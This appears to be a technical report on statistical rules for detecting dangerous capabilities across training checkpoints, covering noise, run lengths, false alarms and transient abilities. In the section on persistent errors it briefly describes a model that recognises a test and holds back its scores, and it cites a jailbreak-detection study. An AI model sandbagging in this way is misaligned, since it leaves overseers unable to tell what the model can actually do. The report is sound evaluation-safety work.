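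Scores on a single long task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. On a test with only a few such tasks, a model could cross or miss the threshold almost by luck.

Testing more checkpoints averages out this kind of noise, but k=3 gives only three tests. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Three scores are therefore unlikely to separate a model just above the threshold from one just below it. Repeating the test on one checkpoint reduces prediction noise as well as testing more checkpoints does.

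Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in comparisons between two models on the same items. In these comparisons, a hard item lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels. This doesn't happen when a developer compares one score with a fixed number, so the finding supports repeated testing less strongly in that case. A developer could regain some of the cancellation by defining the threshold as the score of a well-understood reference model on the same items.

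### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also move because each checkpoint is a slightly different model. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. Over the last 20% of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of the multiple-choice score was 2.9 points, around an average of 50.7. It was 0.5 points for mathematical reasoning and 0.6 for the overall average. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late into training, and larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

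Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured the same thing on the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, taken 1,000 training steps apart. They give the standard deviation as a share of the average score:

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
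| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Minerva MATH 500 (harder mathematics) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

The values in the table are percentages of the average score, so 3.7% at an average score of 60 is about 2.2 points. Part of the decline from left to right probably reflects higher average scores, which make the same fluctuation a smaller percentage, so the table doesn't contradict Nishida and colleagues. The highest values belong to small models on tasks they can barely do. A model tested for a dangerous capability early in training can probably barely do the task either.

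Both studies focus on the end of training, but a monitoring rule has to work throughout. Their figures may still be a fair guide to earlier checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that, in one-billion-parameter models, benchmarks with noisy scores at the final checkpoints also had noisy scores over the whole training run (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match).

A longer test only partly solves the problem. In the same study, scores on about 30,000 machine-written questions fluctuated more than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, an established science test. The subject of the test matters too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared twelve pairs of models at one checkpoint, then by their average scores over several. On a grammar benchmark, the model that scored higher at the single checkpoint had the lower average in five or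 six of the twelve pairs. No pair reversed on the averages for practical tasks.

This is the error that a consecutive-checkpoint rule handles best, provided that neighbouring checkpoints fluctuate independently, which they may not. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports scores on a 19-item test during two reinforcement learning runs. The lowest score was 14, and in each run a series of consecutive checkpoints scored 18 or 19. If errors cluster in this way, several threshold crossings in a row are weaker evidence than they appear, and the false-alarm rate rises.

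Measurement error explains only part of the fluctuation. A checkpoint that scores well may really be better than its neighbours, and GitHub's developers used this by testing more closely spaced checkpoints to find the best ones. Both of the models they shipped had the highest score in their training run. Some of that was presumably luck, since one item on a 19-item test is worth more than 5 points. But someone who stole a set of checkpoints could search for the best one in the same way, and an average over neighbouring checkpoints would understate how capable it was.

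### Errors that persist across checkpoints

Weak elicitation can hide a capability for an entire training run. Madaan and colleagues trained ten seven-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, which lists the possible answers and asks for a letter, the models stayed at about the 25% that guessing would give and finished at 25.9%. When the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, the final score was 37.5%. With a threshold of 30%, at most an occasional stray score in the standard format would have counted toward a rule, however many checkpoints the developer tested.

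The format that gave the higher score also changed during training. In a larger model, the score in the standard format jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook the score in the alternative format. The fully trained Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the alternative. A developer therefore can't choose one format at the start and assume it will stay the best. Testing in both and recording the higher score would reduce the risk of missing a real crossing, but it would also produce slightly more false crossings, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high.

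Faulty grading also affects every checkpoint. If the answer key is wrong, even a model that knew everything would lose those points at every checkpoint. A grader that is too lenient instead gives credit at one checkpoint after another for, say, a fluent but unworkable procedure. Heineman and colleagues used an earlier audit of MMLU that found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors. Ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Erratic scores may therefore help locate faulty questions, although they would have missed the other ten subjects.

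A leaked test is probably the most deceptive case, because the score rises and stays high, which the rule counts as confirmation. A model that recognises the test may instead lower its scores by holding back. If it starts doing this halfway through training, its scores fall, the counter resets, and evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether the model has really lost the capability.

To correct such errors, the developer has to change the test, for example by writing new questions that have never been shared outside the company, having a second grader check a sample of answers, or fine-tuning the model on the task to see whether the score rises.

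### Scoring rules that create a jump

The scoring method can make gradual progress look sudden. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of exact-match scoring. If the correct answer is "orange", then "orang" and "asdf" both score zero, so a model can get much closer to the answer without any change in its score.

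The effect is stronger in tasks with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and the test counts only a perfect series of 20 steps, the chance of success is p²⁰:

| Success rate on each step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the whole task | 1% | 4% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

When a model improves steadily at each step, its all-or-nothing score barely changes at first and then rises steeply. The rise is real, so further checkpoints will confirm it. The score is misleading only about how suddenly the ability arrived. If the harmful activity requires 20 correct steps in a row, the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of present danger. But it gives poor warning. In the table, a rise of only 4 points in the success rate on each step takes the score from 36 to 82, which is more than a 30-point safety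 buffer would cover.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies fluctuations in the range where the threshold is likely to be. When the success rate on each step moves between 94% and 96%, the score for the whole task moves between 29% and 44%. A model whose underlying skill hardly changes could cross a 40% threshold at one checkpoint and fall well below it at the next.

Continuous measures are usually steadier. One, bits-per-byte, measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, even when the model would have given a different answer. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the noise between checkpoints. Switching to bits-per-byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming benchmark. Madaan and colleagues measured how consistently scores improved during training, on a scale where 1 means they improved at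 every checkpoint. With a continuous measure, the figure rose from 0.79 to 0.98 for HumanEval but fell from 0.74 to 0.30 for GSM8K. Continuous scores of this kind also depend on a reference answer, so a model could score poorly while reaching the same harmful result by a different route.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for sudden improvement across four sizes of a code-writing model and found none. Their result is weak evidence about whether larger models would improve suddenly. On the bug-fixing task, for example, the exact-match scores for one set of instructions were 0, 0, 0 and 1%, so even the largest model had barely started to succeed.

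### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Some jumps do not come from the scoring rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, kept those jumps under other measures. That analysis was by Schaeffer and colleagues, the best-known proponents of the view that sudden capabilities are a "mirage" of measurement. The larger model trained by Madaan and colleagues also jumped on MMLU within a single training run, in both accuracy and a continuous score.

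Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely could not. Depending on the seed, performance could therefore improve smoothly or jump suddenly as model size increased. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, even where the most common result changed abruptly.

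They found a similar division in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Training 80 language models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they reset its last layers to random values 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most versions scored close to zero. With 10%, one group remained near zero while another learned to give answers in the required form and scored at least 25%. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss, which is continuous, instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that there was only one group (p < 0.001). The versions did form a single group when measured by their loss on the training text.

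These experiments compare model sizes and training mixtures, not successive checkpoints, so they don't measure how noisy scores are within one training run. They do show that a sharp rise can be real, and they give reason to doubt that one training run predicts the next, even when the developer repeats the recipe. *ATMA* (2026), which is not about emergence, reports three training runs of one model design that ended with almost the same loss on short texts, between 2.81 and 2.82, but with losses of 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07 on very long texts (lower is better). The runs differed in hardware or batch size as well as random start, so the cause is uncertain.

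Testing more checkpoints from one training run can't reveal variation between seeds, because the checkpoints all share the same seed. A developer that bases its threshold or testing schedule on an earlier model may therefore be wrong about whether a capability will emerge early or late in training.

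## How run length changes false alarms and delay

The effect of a longer run length depends on two rates. The false-crossing rate, p, is the chance that a checkpoint without the capability scores at or above the threshold, and the detection rate, q, is the chance that a checkpoint with the capability does so. If scoring errors are independent between checkpoints, each extra required crossing makes false alarms much rarer and adds only a few checkpoints to the delay. In practice, the errors are partly shared, so a longer run reduces false alarms by less than it would if they were independent.

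### The expected wait for k crossings in a row

Let r be the chance that any one checkpoint crosses the threshold, and let E(k) be the average number of tested checkpoints until the first run of k crossings. A run of k begins with a run of k−1, which takes E(k−1) checkpoints on average. The next checkpoint then completes the longer run with probability r. With probability 1−r it falls short, the counter resets to zero, and the whole wait starts again. Therefore

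E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + (1−r) × E(k),

which rearranges to E(k) = (E(k−1) + 1)/r. Since E(0) is zero, E(1) is 1/r, E(2) is 1/r + 1/r², and in general

E(k) = (1 − r^k) / (r^k (1 − r)).

Koutras credits the problem of how long it takes to get k consecutive successes to the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Statisticians now call the distribution of this wait the geometric distribution of order k, the subject of *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (2023). Drekic and Spivey (2021) derive the full distribution and its average in *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes*. For a fair coin, the average is 2(2^k − 1) flips, which Khare (2024) derives by a different method in *Generalization of Arithmetico-Geometric Series and the Expectation Value of a k-Run*.

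The same formula gives the time to a false alarm when r = p and the time to a correct declaration when r = q:

| Chance that a checkpoint crosses | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (without the capability) | 20 | 420 | about 8,420 |
| 0.18 (without it, but close to the threshold) | 5.6 | 36 | 208 |
| 0.5 (with the capability, weak test) | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 (with the capability, good test) | 1.25 | 2.81 | 4.77 |

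If each checkpoint independently crosses the threshold with probability r, requiring a k-th consecutive crossing adds 1/r^k checkpoints to the average wait for a declaration. When the capability is absent and the crossing probability is p = 0.05, requiring a third crossing adds 8,000 checkpoints to the average time before a false alarm. When the capability is present and the probability is q = 0.8, it adds only about two checkpoints to the average time before a correct declaration. This difference is the main argument for a run length above one.

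The two middle rows are less favourable. A model with a true success rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching 50% on a 100-item test (see the previous section), so three false crossings in a row would take 208 checkpoints on average instead of 8,420. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold reaches it on about half of its tests. If that level is already dangerous, the k=3 rule takes 14 checkpoints on average to declare it, which could be a large part of a training run.

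The waits in the table include the checkpoint that completes the run. If the capability is present from one tested checkpoint onwards and the counter starts at zero there, the average detection delay is therefore one checkpoint shorter than the wait. For q = 0.8, the delay is 0.25 checkpoints with k=1, 1.81 with k=2 and 3.77 with k=3. The smallest possible delay is k−1 checkpoints, and any further delay comes from low scores that reset the counter.

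### False alarms over a whole training run

A developer tests a limited number of checkpoints, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the training run is often more useful than the average time to one. Let F(n) be the chance that a run of k false crossings has occurred by checkpoint n. MathPages' *Bernoulli Trials* gives a rule for calculating it one checkpoint at a time:

F(n) = F(n−1) + p^k (1−p) [1 − F(n−k−1)],

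starting from F(n) = 0 for n below k and F(k) = p^k. The added term is the chance that the first run ends exactly at checkpoint n. For this to happen, the last k checkpoints must all cross, the one before them must not, and no run can have occurred earlier. Philippou and Makri, in *Longest Success Runs and Fibonacci-Type Polynomials*, give a direct formula for the same probability.

With 40 tested checkpoints and p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87% for k=1, 9% for k=2 and 0.5% for k=3. An ordinary threshold with a 5% error rate on each test would therefore usually raise a false alarm at some point in a training run of this length. For the model with p = 0.18, the chance is close to 100% for k=1, 67% for k=2 and 17% for k=3. False alarms about this model do less harm than most because it is close to the threshold and may soon cross it with further training.

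Most developers test for several capabilities at once, and every test adds another chance of error. If each test has a probability F of a false alarm during the training run, M independent tests have a probability of 1 − (1−F)^M that at least one of them raises one:

| Number of tests | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 61% | 4% |

A developer that runs ten tests and uses k=2 should therefore expect at least one false alarm in most training runs. This figure is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the tests are independent. A checkpoint that happens to be better than its neighbours may score well on several tests at once, so false alarms would tend to occur together and more training runs would have none. The average number of tests that raise a false alarm during a training run is ten times F whether or not the tests are independent.

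### When one false crossing makes the next more likely

The probabilities for k = 3 are small because the false-crossing rate is cubed. With p = 0.05, the chance that three consecutive false crossings start at a given checkpoint is 0.05³, or 0.000125. Cubing the rate is valid only if false crossings at different checkpoints are independent.

If a false crossing is instead followed by another with probability 0.7, the chance of three in a row starting at a given checkpoint is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245, which is 196 times the chance when crossings are independent. *Reliability Chains* describes the general form of this model, in which the chance of another success depends on the length of the current run.

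The effect on a whole training run is just as large. If the overall false-crossing rate stays at 5% but the crossings arrive in clusters, so that a checkpoint following a low score has only a 1.6% chance of crossing, the chance of at least one false alarm over 40 checkpoints is about 49% with k=1, 37% with k=2 and 27% with k=3. Clustering lowers the risk for k=1, because the same number of false crossings falls into fewer groups, but it removes most of the benefit of a longer run length. Requiring a third crossing reduces the risk only from 37% to 27%, compared with 9% to 0.5% under independence.

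The value of 0.7 is illustrative, not measured, but shared test items alone can produce strong dependence. Suppose the developer reuses the same items at every checkpoint in the 100-item test from the previous section, and the test's error comes equally from the choice of items and from chance in the model's answers. If a model crosses 5% of the time on average over possible sets of items, the probability of three crossings in a row is about 0.005, assuming normally distributed errors. That is 40 times the probability under independence, even if the checkpoints add no further correlation.

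Closely spaced checkpoints also tend to share the temporary ups and downs of training. Suppose the correlation between two scores' errors falls exponentially with distance and is 0.5 between neighbours. The average of three scores is then about as precise as the average of 1.6 independent scores. If the developer tests twice as often, the correlation between neighbours rises to about 0.71, and the average of three scores is only about as precise as that of 1.3 independent ones. The developer can then get three crossings in half the training time, but they provide less confirmation.

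*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar calculation for a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. The detector averages evidence over the last ten prompts and requires the average to reach a threshold at three consecutive steps. The three averages contain 30 values but cover only twelve different prompts, eight of which appear in all three. In the paper's bound on false alarms, this evidence counts as about 11 observations, barely more than the ten in a single average. A developer would have the same problem if it smoothed capability scores by averaging neighbouring checkpoints and then required several smoothed scores in a row to reach the threshold.

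To measure the dependence, a developer needs a series of scores from models that lack the capability, taken at the same spacing and with the same test items as in the real training run. The share of scores above the threshold gives p, but the developer also needs to check how often one false crossing follows another, because p doesn't show whether they cluster. If they often do, wider spacing or new items may reduce false alarms more than a larger k would.

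### Converting the delay to training compute

The declaration comes at least k−1 intervals after the first crossing, so the delay depends on how much training each interval contains. If a developer spreads 40 tested checkpoints evenly over a training run's compute, each interval contains 2.5% of the total. With k=3, at least 5% of the run's compute falls between the first of the three crossings and the declaration.

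The average delay from onset is longer because onset can happen anywhere between two tested checkpoints, which adds half an interval on average before the developer can detect it, and because low scores can reset the counter. For q = 0.8 and independent scores, the average total delay is about 1.9% of the run's compute with k=1, 5.8% with k=2 and 10.7% with k=3, if enough training remains.

Some waits are much longer than the average. With q = 0.8 and k = 3, the chance of a declaration is 51% by the third checkpoint that has the capability, 72% by the fifth, and 96% by the tenth. If the capability first appears at checkpoint 36 of 40, only five checkpoints have it, and there is a 28% chance that the training run ends without a declaration. A capability that first appears at checkpoint 39 can't satisfy k = 3 unless the model falsely crossed the threshold at checkpoint 38.

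Testing more often shortens the delay but can cause more false alarms. If the developer tests 80 checkpoints instead of 40 and the scores remain independent, the average delay with k=3 falls from 10.7% to 5.3% of the run's compute, while the chance of a false alarm rises only from about 0.5% to 0.9%. However, closer spacing makes independence less plausible. If neighbouring errors become more strongly correlated, the developer still declares sooner, but false alarms are more likely than this calculation predicts.

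### The safety buffer that the delay requires

The model may become more capable during the delay. Without noise, the k × g formula given above for Google's alert thresholds gives a buffer of 9 points when k = 3 and scores rise 3 points per checkpoint. With noise, the buffer must be larger, because a single score that is low by chance can restart the count while the model keeps improving.

As an example, let the model's true score rise by 3 points per checkpoint from well below the alert threshold, and let each measured score have an independent, normally distributed error of 5 points. The detection rate no longer stays constant. It is 50% when the true score is at the threshold, 73% when it is 3 points above, and 96% when it is 9 points above. The table gives the chance that the developer has declared the capability by the time the true score reaches each level:

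| Points above the alert threshold | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 92% | 42% | 10% |
| 6 | 99% | 73% | 34% |
| 9 | over 99% | 93% | 65% |
| 12 | over 99% | 99% | 87% |
| 15 | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

To have at least a 95% chance of declaring the capability before the model exceeds the dangerous level, the developer would need a buffer of about 6 points with k=1, 12 with k=2 and 15 with k=3. With k=3 and the 9-point buffer from the noise-free formula, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the developer had not yet declared it when the model reached the dangerous level. If checkpoints are 2.5% of the run's compute apart, the 15-point buffer corresponds to 12.5% of the training run.

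The higher chances for k=1 include early declarations. In this example, k=1 has a 39% chance of triggering a declaration before the true score reaches the alert threshold. An early warning may be useful because the model is getting closer to the dangerous level, so the seriousness of this drawback depends on how the developer responds to a declaration. The alert threshold is 15 points below the dangerous level, and with a buffer this wide, some models will set off the alert and then finish training without ever becoming dangerous.

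Assuming a steady rise of 3 points is also fairly optimistic. If the score jumps past the whole buffer between two checkpoints, as all-or-nothing scores can, no run length k gives a warning before the jump. A smaller k only shortens the time the dangerous model spends under the old precautions.

### Quality control and radar

Factories and radar operators faced the same choice long before AI developers did. On a Shewhart control chart, a factory plots production measurements and investigates when one falls more than three standard deviations from the process average. The chart detects large shifts quickly but responds slowly to small, lasting ones. In 1941, Walter Shewhart suggested extra tests for patterns across several measurements, and the Western Electric Company included such tests in its 1956 quality-control handbook. One of these "runs rules" gives a signal when two of three successive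 points lie more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side.

In *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, Champ and Woodall (1987) showed how to calculate the exact performance of Shewhart charts with runs rules using Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The counter in a consecutive-checkpoint rule is a simple example, because its next value depends only on its current value and the next score. Champ and Woodall also compared Shewhart charts with and without runs rules to a cumulative chart, which adds up deviations over time.

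Factories use runs rules in almost the opposite way to a consecutive-checkpoint rule. They keep the three-standard-deviation limit for single points and add a second, less extreme limit that several points must pass, so the combined chart gives more signals, both true and false. A developer that keeps one threshold and raises the run length k from 1 to 3 gets fewer of both. To follow the factory approach, the developer would have to lower the threshold for the run and could keep a higher one for single scores.

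Radar engineers used repeated threshold crossings to separate real echoes from noise. In *A coincidence procedure for signal detection*, Schwartz (1956) studied a rule that requires at least m of n successive pulses to exceed a voltage threshold. When m equals n, the crossings must be consecutive. Schwartz compared this m-out-of-n rule with the statistically best procedure, which adds up the signal strength of all the pulses before applying a threshold. Even the best version of the m-out-of-n rule needed about 1.4 decibels (roughly 38%) more power.

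The loss occurs because a count ignores how far each pulse exceeds the threshold, just as a consecutive-checkpoint rule treats passing scores of 50 and 90 alike. Schwartz considered only signals of constant strength, so the 38% can't be applied to a model that is still improving. Endresen and Hedemark (1961) reported that requiring two or three hits in a row could make a radar more resistant to random interference but reduced its normal detection range.

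### Why a longer streak can detect more

At a fixed threshold, a longer run length can only delay or prevent a declaration. For example, a k=3 rule can't trigger before a k=1 rule, because three crossings in a row include a first crossing. But a longer run length also reduces false alarms, and detection can improve if the developer lowers the threshold in response.

Suppose that a harmless model has a true score of 40, that the capability raises it to 50, and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error of 5 points. For each k, choose the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm over 40 harmless checkpoints at 5%:

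| Run length | Threshold | False-crossing rate | Detection rate | Average wait (checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 55.1 | 0.13% | 15% | 6.5 |
| k=2 | 48.9 | 3.7% | 58% | 4.7 |
| k=3 | 46.0 | 11.5% | 79% | 4.9 |
| k=4 | 44.1 | 20% | 88% | 5.6 |

If one crossing is enough for a declaration (k=1), only an unusually high score may trigger one, so the threshold has to be above the capable model's true score, and most checkpoints score below the threshold. Requiring two consecutive crossings (k=2) lets the developer set the threshold below the true score, and the declaration comes almost two checkpoints sooner on average. Requiring three crossings is no faster than requiring two, and requiring four is slower.

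The result depends on the size of the change. If the capability raised the true score to 65 instead of 50, the k=1 rule would usually declare emergence at the first capable checkpoint, while the k=3 rule would need three capable checkpoints even if all of them crossed the threshold. The factory charts show the same pattern, since a single-point limit detects large shifts quickly and runs rules help with small ones.

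Qian and colleagues tested this effect by varying the required streak from one to four. Their detector monitors a stream of jailbreak prompts and looks for a switch to an attack method it has not seen before. For each prompt, it calculates how poorly each known attack method explains the model's internal response. It then averages this evidence over ten prompts and keeps the value for the known method that fits best. It raises an alarm when that value stays at or above the threshold for the required number of consecutive steps.

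The researchers ran 330 configurations covering two collections of harmful requests, four open models and eleven attack methods. In each one, they withheld one method to use as the unknown attack. They set a new threshold for each streak length using only the known methods. The limits on false alarms were the same for every streak length, at about 3% for streams from one known method and 5% for streams that switched between two.

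| Required streak | Unknown attacks detected | Average delay when detected (prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 42.8% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 46.7% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 52.1% | 10.0 |

Detection rose because the threshold fell, from 2.541 for a streak of two to 2.386 for three and 2.234 for four. Known attacks mostly caused isolated crossings, while unknown ones tended to cause several in a row. Requiring a longer streak filtered out the isolated crossings, so false alarms stayed within the limits at a lower threshold, and weaker evidence of an unknown attack could trigger an alarm.

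The improvement from one step to two is the clearest result. The ranking among streaks of two, three and four is less certain because their 95% intervals overlap heavily, from 32–58% for two to 38–69% for four. The size of the gain also depends on the limits used to set the threshold. In a separate comparison with a 5% limit for both kinds of false alarm, a streak of three detected 46.6% of unknown attacks and a single crossing detected 37.6%, a difference of 9 points instead of 26.

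The delays cover only the attacks that the detector caught, so a detector that catches more of the difficult cases may have a longer average delay for that reason alone. Requiring a longer streak also adds waiting time directly, and the table can't separate the two effects.

For AI training, the study supports setting the threshold and run length together, but it doesn't show which k to use. The detector received 40 prompts after each switch, and each took little time to process, whereas a developer may have fewer than 40 checkpoints in the whole training run. The switch to a new attack method was also sudden, while a capability may grow slowly across many checkpoints. Most importantly, Qian and colleagues had many examples of known attacks to measure false alarms on. They fixed the run length at three in advance because it was the shortest length for which runs of crossings were rare in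 a pilot on known attacks.

A developer without comparable data from harmless models can't tell how far it can lower the threshold when it raises k. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, it gets the longer delay without the gain in detection. If it lowers the threshold too far, false alarms may become more common than with k=1.

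## Capabilities that appear and then disappear

The delay calculations so far assume that a model keeps a capability once it acquires it. A transient capability may disappear before the counter reaches k, so requiring a longer run can prevent the declaration instead of delaying it.

### How long a capability has to last

Suppose a capability is present at L consecutive tested checkpoints and absent at all others. If L is smaller than k, the number of consecutive crossings the rule requires, the developer will miss the capability however reliably the test detects it, unless false crossings just before or after it complete the run. With k=3, L=2, a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-crossing rate of 0.05, false crossings complete the run about 6% of the time.

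If L is at least k, the developer still needs k crossings in a row within the L checkpoints. Take L=4 and k=3, with a detection rate of 0.8 and independent scores. The three crossings can start in only two places:

- They start at the first of the four checkpoints if the first three scores all reach the threshold. The probability is 0.8³ = 0.512. The fourth score doesn't matter, because the developer has already declared the capability.
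- They start at the second checkpoint if the first score falls short and the other three reach the threshold. The probability is 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024.

These outcomes can't both happen, so their probabilities add up to 0.6144, or 61.4%.

More generally, when L is between k and 2k, the chance of detection is

q^k × [1 + (L−k)(1−q)],

where q is the detection rate. Each checkpoint beyond the k-th gives the crossings one more place to start. For k=2 and L=4, the formula gives 0.64 × 1.4, or 89.6%. With k=1, the developer misses the capability only if all four scores fall short, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The table extends the calculation to other durations, using the rule for F(n) in the previous section where L is larger than 2k:

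| Checkpoints with the capability (L) | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 76.8% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 97.2% | 81.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 90.9% |

To have at least a 95% chance of being detected, a capability must last two checkpoints if the rule requires one positive result (k=1), six if it requires two in a row (k=2) and ten if it requires three in a row (k=3). If the developer tests 40 evenly spaced checkpoints, ten of them span a quarter of the training run. A weaker test widens the differences between the rules. With a detection rate of 0.5 per checkpoint and a capability that lasts four checkpoints (L=4), the chance of detection is 94% for k=1, 50% for k=2 and 19% for k=3.

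L depends on the testing schedule as well as on the model. For example, testing twice as often raises L from 4 to 8 and the chance of detection with k=3 from 61% to 91%, as long as the scores remain independent.

A consecutive-checkpoint rule is just as likely to miss a capability that emerges late in training. A developer can still catch that capability by testing the finished model, but the test would not detect one that disappeared during training.

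### Abilities that models lose during training

Researchers have seen models, mostly small ones trained on harmless tasks, lose abilities they had clearly acquired. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave networks eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth to label. A network could label the ninth by finding a matching image among the eight and copying its label, which is a form of in-context learning, or by remembering from training which label belonged to which character.

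The researchers measured in-context learning alone by randomly replacing the labels with 0 and 1, which made the remembered labels useless. Accuracy on this test first rose above 50%, the level expected from guessing, and later fell back. The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, kept falling, and the networks labelled the ordinary training sequences perfectly. A developer watching only those two measures would not have noticed that in-context learning had appeared and then declined.

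An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning had peaked, so its results did not show the ability disappearing. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They found the decline in networks of different depths, with no sign that greater depth protected against it. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Whether an ability lasts can therefore depend on details of the training method.

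Language models can lose abilities during training. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether they matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", the model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". One model was right on 94% of such items by step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500. It still gave the right pronoun after "Tom cried because", so it had not forgotten how such sentences work. The general tendency of web text to use "he" had displaced the rule of matching the pronoun to the name.

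The rule survived in all nine models that the researchers trained on simple children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, and in none of those trained on web text, where this is rarer. Dangerous technical knowledge is presumably also rare in ordinary text, which might make it more prone to such losses, though knowledge of how to grow a virus, for example, is quite different from a pronoun rule that competes with a more common pattern.

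This example also shows how much the spacing of the tests matters. In the runs where Li and Sreedhar could date the collapse reliably, it began at about step 2,800 or 3,000. If the rule held from step 925 until step 2,800, tests every 100 steps would include about 19 checkpoints with the ability, and k=3 would almost certainly detect it. Tests every 1,000 steps would include only two, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is too few for k=3.

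Howe found a partial loss in the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This score reflects how strongly some part of the network attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, a mechanism many models rely on for in-context learning. The score jumped at about 2.1 billion tokens of training but fell from 0.93 to 0.36 at 67 billion. This result comes from one model, and the score describes an internal mechanism, not success at a task.

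### Lost answers behind a rising score

A model can also lose particular abilities while its overall score improves. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) further trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions). They tested eight checkpoints from each run and counted the questions that a model answered correctly at some earlier checkpoint but got wrong at the last one.

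On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, models solved 15% to 19% of all questions at some checkpoint but failed them at the end of training, depending on the model and the training method. On MATH-500, the range was 6.4% to 29.8%. For example, the general seven-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 58.7% of the OlympiadBench problems at one checkpoint or another, but only 39.7% at the end.

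The highest figure in the study, 56.1%, is weak evidence of forgetting because it comes from GPQA, a four-choice science test. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would be expected to get 65% of the questions right at some earlier checkpoint and wrong at the last. Even on the mathematics tests, the researchers took only one answer per question from each checkpoint, so some of the apparent forgetting may come from questions that the model was always about as likely to get right as wrong.

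A second experiment gives better evidence that the checkpoints really differed. For each problem, Li and colleagues compared drawing 64 answers from one model's final checkpoint with spreading the 64 over eight of its checkpoints. Spreading them raised the chance of at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 13 on another competition and by 4 on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems.

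A consecutive-checkpoint rule applied to the overall score can't detect losses of this kind. Li and colleagues also compared existing models before and after fine-tuning. One model with seven billion parameters improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on OlympiadBench, but it answered 9.2% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterward. If those questions covered the hardest step in making a weapon, the overall scores would exaggerate the danger of the later model and understate that of the earlier one.

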